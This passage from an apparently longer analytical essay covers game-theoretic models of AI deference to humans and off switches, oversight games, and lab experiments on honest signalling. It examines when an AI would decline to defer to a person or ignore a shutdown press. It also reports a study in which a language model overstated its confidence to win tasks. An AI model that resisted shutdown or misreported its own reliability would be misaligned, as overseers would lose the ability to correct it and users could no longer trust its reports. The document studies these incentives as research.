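Even then, this kind of caution doesn't make the AI more likely to bypass the human. Her veto replaces some gains and some losses with 0, which a cautious agent values at least as much as an ordinary one does. So if an AI that maximised its expected payoff would rather defer than act at once, the cautious AI would too. The AI in the example avoids the report by doing nothing. This argument assumes that the value of shutting down is certain. If stopping were risky and carrying on were safe, as might happen with machinery halted halfway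 through a job, the same AI would carry on without asking.

Designers could also avoid such decision rules. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but sees a real drawback, because the AI could then not share people's attitudes to risk.

An AI may also doubt that it will draw the right conclusion from what it hears. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction. Suppose the AI in the running example expects to misread the human's perfectly accurate report one time in four and then act on its mistake. Listening is then worth about 0.46 to it, less than the 0.5 from acting blindly, so it prefers not to listen. A binding switch avoids this problem.

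### An AI that doubts the answer

Neth also objects that the AI may doubt whether the human's choice reveals her actual preferences. She may deceive herself, or the AI may mishear her.

In Neth's example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always matches her preference, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask. Now suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whichever she prefers. Deferring is then worth

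0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. An AI that is confident enough in its plan will prefer not to ask, however small the chance of a misleading answer.

Rob meets all the conditions of Good's theorem and would still be willing to hear Alice's answer. If she is wrong 2% of the time, listening is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring is worth about 39.7, because Rob would have to do what she said. Neth concludes that an AI can have an incentive to learn from a human without having an incentive to defer to them.

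One reply is that Rob is right to book, because if his beliefs are reasonable, Alice is better off on average with an assistant that doesn't defer to her occasional mistakes. Neth answers that Rob's beliefs may not be reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, because the AI would defer if they got it wrong. But if deference depends on what the AI believes beforehand about people's preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

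Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare, but Neth sees no reason to expect this, since people often send misleading signals about what they want. Neth adds that a single failure could be irreversible, borrowing Stuart Russell's example of an AI that carries out a plan to stop climate change and permanently turns the sky orange.

But high stakes can also strengthen the incentive to defer. If the bad outcomes in the hotel example were worth −100 on average instead of −5, deferring would be better until Alice answered wrongly nearly 20% of the time. An AI that understands how bad an orange sky would be therefore has more reason to ask about it than about a hotel. This helps only if the AI takes the possibility of such harm seriously, which also depends on its prior beliefs.

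### When a request counts as a warning

In two recent models, the AI decides at each step whether to consult a human, and the human decides whether to look into its requests. The models differ in what the two players know.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds such a choice to an AI that has already been trained. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can correct the AI or shut it down only if it asks and she oversees. Both players see the full situation and know each other's preferences, so she learns nothing about the world from a request.

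The main theorem is that if the AI gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the human is no worse off. This requires a potential game, in which any change in a player's payoff from changing strategy alone equals the change in a single quantity common to both players. It also requires that the human gets no separate benefit from the requests themselves. If the two players have the same payoff, the result is immediate.

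Overman and Bayati also cover players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward at each step is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99, this is 400κ, so even a small difference in rewards could allow a large loss.

The model was tested on 144 tasks in which an AI uses tools such as email or a smart lock, with language models playing both the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. This shows that two language models trained on the same reward can learn when to consult each other. It is weak evidence about human supervisors, because the "human" was a model that learned alongside the AI.

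In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. To a safety-minded operator, this is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot can detect a broken bracket, but the operator can't and thinks there is a 30% chance of one. Each request costs 100.

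She estimates that the proposal is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she lets the robot go ahead even if it asks. A robot that expects this won't give up 100 to make a request that changes nothing, so it goes ahead even though it knows the bracket is broken.

If she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a broken bracket, she can infer from a request that the proposal is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot isn't sure she is safety-minded, since another operator might want the item even if a bracket is broken. It should ask if it thinks the chance that she is safety-minded is above 100/840, or about 12%, however rare broken brackets are. If it thinks this chance is one half, the agreement raises the average payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

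An operator who ignores the meaning of the request stops the robot only if she already thinks the chance of a broken bracket is above 34%. Tong calls the resulting loss the price of requests that aren't credible. This operator makes the same mistake as Garber and colleagues' human who disregards the AI's cue.

The robot has no reason to raise false alarms, because it shares the operator's payoff. The manager who wants extra money for her project, by contrast, can't make an exact request credible even if the AI understands her perfectly. The robot's requests are useful as long as both sides understand what they mean and the robot doesn't make them too often. If it asked about every shelf, the operator would learn nothing from a request. Suppose only one shelf in 20 has a broken bracket. If the robot also asked about more than one sound shelf in ten, a request would leave her estimate of the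 chance of a broken bracket below 34%, and she would let the robot go ahead. An AI that asks too often, like Freedman and Gleave's household robot, can therefore teach people to ignore the requests that matter.

When the same situation recurs, an operator who ignores requests can learn from accidents. A broken bracket causes an accident in nine out of ten attempts and a sound shelf never does, so the first accident shows her that the bracket is broken, but only after the harm is done. The robot can also ask even though it expects her to ignore the request this time. If she thinks about the request afterwards, she will stop the next attempt. Tong shows that a robot that has found a broken bracket does better by always asking than by never asking if the chance that she is safety-minded exceeds 12% divided by γ, or about 13% when γ = 0.9. How the robot should combine such requests with what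 she learns from accidents is an open problem.

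## Whether people and AI systems behave as the models assume

Most of the models so far assume that players predict what everyone else will do and respond as well as they can. Real people may be more honest than the manager who wants extra money for her project. They may also accept information that a strategic player would refuse. Economists have tested both possibilities in laboratory games, in which students usually play for small amounts of money against people they can't identify. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know what each player gains by lying or looking at the information.

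### How much senders reveal

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests differed more from the receivers'. Average earnings on both sides were also very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But the senders' messages revealed more about the facts than that equilibrium allows, and the receivers relied on them more, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

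Messages are more informative than the theory predicts, so receivers who rely heavily on them aren't necessarily too trusting. In the funding example, an AI loses more by believing every request from a manager with a bias of 0.4 than by ignoring her. But if more than about 48% of managers with this bias simply ask for the right amount, the AI loses less by believing every request than by ignoring them all. The best way to treat a biased person's messages therefore depends on how common honesty is, which we can't learn from the theory.

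Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, used students in Taiwan to repeat a 2010 experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. The sender knows which of five states is true and has an incentive to exaggerate. Like those in the original experiment, the Taiwanese senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts. The same students then played a simpler version with three states, and their behaviour came closer to equilibrium. Some of the extra honesty may therefore come from the difficulty of working out how to mislead somebody.

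Trust can also break down. *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?* describes an experiment with three potential buyers of an object that could be one of two types. A buyer could pay to learn the type and then sell a report to the others, who could not check it. In theory, one buyer should learn the type directly, one should buy the report and one should remain uninformed. The players bought far fewer reports than the theory predicts and had almost stopped buying them by the last repetitions.

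### Why senders tell the truth

People may tell the truth because they dislike lying, or because they expect the truth to serve them best. The difference matters to an AI that learns from them, because people who dislike lying may stay honest after learning how the AI uses their messages, while those who were honest out of self-interest may not.

An influential 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy supports the first explanation. One player knew which of two options would pay the other player more and sent them a true or false message about it. Gneezy found that people considered how much a lie would hurt the other player. They were also less willing to take money at the other player's expense when they had to lie to get it than when they could choose the same outcome directly. In *Would I lie to you?*, first published in 2009, Hurkens and Kartik (2025) argue that Gneezy's data also fit a simpler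 account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared the two explanations directly, with 240 students in Hong Kong. In their main game, the sender sees a colour, which is equally likely to be blue or green, and tells the receiver "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. In each cell, the sender's payoff comes first:

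| The receiver's choice | Sender sees blue | Sender sees green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If the receiver believed every message, a sender who saw green would get 10 by saying "green" and 30 by saying "blue". The receiver therefore can't trust "blue". In equilibrium the receiver learns nothing, always chooses Z and gets 50. In the experiment, receivers earned significantly more than 50 on average, so the senders' messages helped them.

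To find out why, Lafky and colleagues had 160 of the students play in teams of two. Before choosing, each student told their teammate what they expected the other side to do, what the team should do and why. The computer then picked one teammate's choice at random and carried it out, so both had a reason to explain their thinking properly. Few senders expected the receivers to play their equilibrium strategy, but the vast majority chose the message that was best for them given their expectations.

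With these payoffs, self-interest can lead a sender to tell the truth. A sender who sees green and expects the receiver to take messages literally does best to say "either", which is true. The receiver then chooses Z, and the sender gets 50 instead of the 30 they would get by lying. A receiver who thought one step further would treat "either" as a sign of green, choose Y and get 80.

Two other tests gave little evidence that honesty or kindness was responsible. In one, each student rolled two dice on a computer and reported the lower number, earning more money for higher reports. Students' honesty in this task did little to predict their honesty in the games. In the other, students knew which rounds would count towards the other side's pay, and Lafky and colleagues found no evidence that this affected what they said. Both results held for the 80 students who played alone.

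In another game, the sender announced a move before both players moved simultaneously. The sender wanted the moves to match, and the receiver wanted them to differ. Receivers did no better than equilibrium predicts, so the extra honesty doesn't extend to every kind of message.

The students played each game only twice and didn't learn the results in between, so they couldn't find out whether lying would have helped them. A person who uses the same AI for months can see what it does with her answers, and her honesty may not last if it depended on what she expected the AI to do. The experiment therefore gives a designer some reason to trust a new user's answers, but less reason to trust the answers of someone who has used the AI for months.

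### Whether people turn down harmful information

Someone who knows that others will react to what she learns should sometimes refuse to learn it, as the follower in the market would if it could. In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, Jamison and Karlan (2008) ran an experiment with 124 people at Berkeley to test whether people recognise such cases.

Pairs of participants bid for a piece of art on behalf of an imaginary boss. The higher bidder paid their own bid and kept the difference between that bid and the art's value to the boss. In one version, each bidder knew only their own value, while in the other, both knew both values. In the first round, the art was worth 65 to one bidder and 63 to the other. If both know this, the first bidder has to bid about 63 to be sure of winning, which leaves a profit of 2. If neither knows the other's value, both can bid well below their own.

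Before playing, the participants said which version they preferred and how much it was worth to them, up to $10. A computer then randomly assigned each of them a version. Those who got the version they wanted paid the amount they had named, and the others received that amount, so a careless answer could cost them money.

Over ten rounds, bidders earned 8.04 on average when the values were private and 5.91 when they were public. Yet 72 of the 105 bidders in the results table preferred public values, although Jamison and Karlan describe the share as roughly half. The bidders who preferred public values were no better at using the extra information, earning 5.59 on average if they got it and 8.01 if they didn't. An earlier, less carefully designed version with 246 students in Durban had similar results.

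Jamison and Karlan suggest that these bidders dislike not knowing the odds. Bidders who avoided bets with unknown probabilities were more likely to want public values, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so this dislike explains at most a small part of the preference. The bidders also weren't told the results of earlier rounds, not even whether they had won, so they couldn't learn from experience what the information was costing them.

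Players did learn in an experiment with 254 participants in Copenhagen. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), pairs of players divided 100 points. The first player demanded some of the points, and then the second did. Each got their demand if the two totalled at most 100, and otherwise both got nothing. The second player decided beforehand whether to see the first player's demand.

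If the first player knows the second will look, the first can demand 99, because the second then does best to ask for the remaining point. If the first player knows the second won't look, an equal split is the obvious outcome. In theory, then, the second player loses about 49 points by seeing the demand. The second player should refuse to look if the first will know about the refusal, and should look otherwise.

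When the first player knew the second player's decision, fewer than 40% of second players refused to look in the first round. By the end of the fifteen rounds, more than 85% did. When the first player didn't know the decision, only 18% refused on average. The average results were:

| Did the second player look? | Did the first player know? | First player's demand | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
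| No | Yes | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| No | No | 59.9 | 21.4 |
| Yes | No | 59.9 | 33.7 |

Players who looked earned about 15 points less than those who refused when the first player knew their choice, and about 12 points more when the first player didn't. The comparison isn't perfect, because the players chose whether to look. But the pattern is the same as for the defender and the farmer, who gained from having information secretly and were harmed by it when others knew they had it.

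The loss was much smaller than the 49 points in the theory because first players didn't dare to demand nearly everything. In a version where the second player always saw the demand, 22% of those who faced a demand of 65 asked for more than the 35 points left, which gave both players nothing. The share rose to 35% for a demand of 75 and 70% for a demand of 80. Demanding 65 earned about 51 points on average, compared with 24 for demanding 80.

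This willingness to accept a loss also matters when a person threatens to use an off switch. In the earlier example, the AI gets 3 from plan A and 1 from plan B, and it ignores the human's threat to stop plan A because she would lose the 1 that plan A gives her. The Copenhagen players often accepted such a loss. Plan A divides the total in the same proportion as a demand of 75. If the human pressed the switch as often as players rejected that demand, the AI would expect about 1.95 from plan A and should still choose it. Players rejected a demand of 80 more than two times in three. If she pressed the switch that often, the AI should give in and choose plan B, even if she had no device that pressed the switch automatically.

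Poulsen and Roos found that players learned to avoid looking, in part from their earnings in earlier rounds. They contrast this with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which firms could choose their output at once or wait and see what their rival did. Waiting was a mistake, as it is for the follower in the market, but many players waited, and the share who did so fell only slowly. One possible reason is that the effect of output on profit is harder to understand than the division of 100 points.

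Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, let pairs of players choose whether to learn which of two games they were about to play. The information was free, and each player heard the other's choice before the game began. The players' interests agreed in some pairs of games and conflicted in others. Kandel and colleagues report that players recognised that giving up the information could make the other player more cooperative, and that they gave it up in the pattern theory predicts.

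People can also overvalue information when nobody reacts to it. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (2006), Loewenstein, Moore and Weber asked participants to predict how well uninformed people would do at a task. A majority hired informed agents to make the predictions and earned less as a result. In a second experiment, a significant number paid for information that lowered their earnings. Loewenstein and colleagues relate this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. Good's theorem doesn't apply to these participants because they use the information incorrectly, much like Neth's AI that expects to misread a report.

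### An AI that reports its own confidence

All these experiments tested how people deal with other people. People may be more willing to mislead software than a stranger, or may not consider that the software is learning from them. The pranksters who taught Tay to make racist remarks did change their messages because a machine was learning from them, but they had nothing to gain from what it learned. The study of commuters who might drive to earn a larger subsidy used real data on journeys but only simulated the pretending.

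An AI may also have a reason to mislead a person. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who can do each task herself or pay an AI to do it. Only the AI knows how likely it is to succeed, and it reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whether it succeeds or fails. The user doesn't know how capable the AI is or whether it is honest, and she sees how well it does only when she gives it the task.

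For example, suppose a finished task is worth 10 to a person, doing it herself takes effort worth 4, and the AI charges 1. She gets 6 by doing the task herself, so she should hand it over only if the AI has more than a 70% chance of success. Half the tasks are easy for the AI, which succeeds at them 90% of the time. The rest are hard, and it succeeds at them 20% of the time. If it reports its confidence honestly, she hands over the easy tasks and gets 8 from each, does the hard ones herself and gets 6 from each, and averages 7. If it always reports high confidence, she learns nothing from its reports, so she does best to do every task herself and gets 6.

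Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game. If the user were sure that an AI with its own interests was reporting honestly, she would blame any failure on bad luck. The AI could then claim high confidence in a hard task without damaging its reputation. In the last round, it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it claims high confidence whenever this could win it the task.

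In the first round, the AI weighs the fee against the risk of a failure that makes the user trust it less. Reporting low confidence protects its reputation, because the user then does the task themselves and never sees how the AI would have done. An AI may even report low confidence in an easy task, but in equilibrium this happens only if the user thinks honest AIs are a minority.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the AI's place and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that a false report could come only from its incentives, not from a poor estimate of its own ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentives also made its reports less accurate and less informative.

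In the example above, suppose the AI claims high confidence on every easy task and on 56% of the hard ones. A user who hands over a hard task gets 1 instead of 6. If she believes the reports, she averages 5.6, which is less than the 6 she would get by ignoring them. The reports have negative value for her once the AI exaggerates on more than 40% of the hard tasks. If she understands how often it exaggerates, she can ignore its reports, and their value is 0.

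Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting would eliminate 68% of what users could gain by delegating. About 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so a user can't recover it however well she understands the AI. She could recover the rest, which would leave her with about half of the possible gain. The loss would be 36% of the possible gain if all the AI systems were able and 562% if none were, in which case users would do far better to work alone. A user who faces only strategic AI systems does better to work alone unless more than 64% of them are able.

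Where the theory predicts that the AI will always claim high confidence, the model sometimes didn't. In these cases, it revealed more than equilibrium predicts, as human senders do. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it underestimated both how readily the user would delegate and how secure its reputation was.

These results show how a language model behaves when it can gain by exaggerating, but not how often AI systems have that incentive in ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues argue that it can arise without any designer intending it. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and other studies have found that this can make models flattering or manipulative. The figures for users' losses come from the two-round model, not from observing users.

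An AI that reports low confidence is in effect signaling that a human should take over, as the warehouse robot does when it finds a broken bracket. The robot shares the operator's payoff, but an AI that earns a fee for every task it takes on has an incentive to hide low confidence. A designer who relies on an AI to report when it needs supervision therefore has to check what the AI gains by not reporting it.

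### A person with a stake at the switch

In *The Confidence Game*, the AI is the sender, whereas an AI that decides whether to heed an off switch is the receiver. To make good use of a press, it would have to consider what the person gains by pressing. Biyani and colleagues found that current models usually stop when told to, but none does so in every situation. Their finding doesn't show whether a model treats the request as information, because a model that simply obeyed orders would also stop.

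None of the experiments described here gives a person both a known private stake and a switch over an AI. The running example could be adapted to test this. A participant would play the human, who knows U and bears a private cost c if the action goes ahead, and the AI would try to earn as much as possible from U alone. The experimenter could vary c, whether the AI knew c, and whether pressing the switch was binding or advisory.

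If participants cared only about their own earnings, they would press 83% of the time at a cost of 1.5. The laboratory results on honesty suggest that some might press less often. Suppose some participants were impartial at this cost, stopping only actions that were actually bad, while the rest protected their own earnings. A binding switch would then benefit the AI if more than five in nine participants were impartial, and harm it if fewer were.

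The same test could separate an AI that weighs a press as information from one that always obeys it. If the press is advisory and the AI knows that the participant is protecting her own earnings, both kinds of AI should stop when her cost is 0.5. At a cost of 1.5, the obedient AI would still stop, but the one that weighs the press would carry on.
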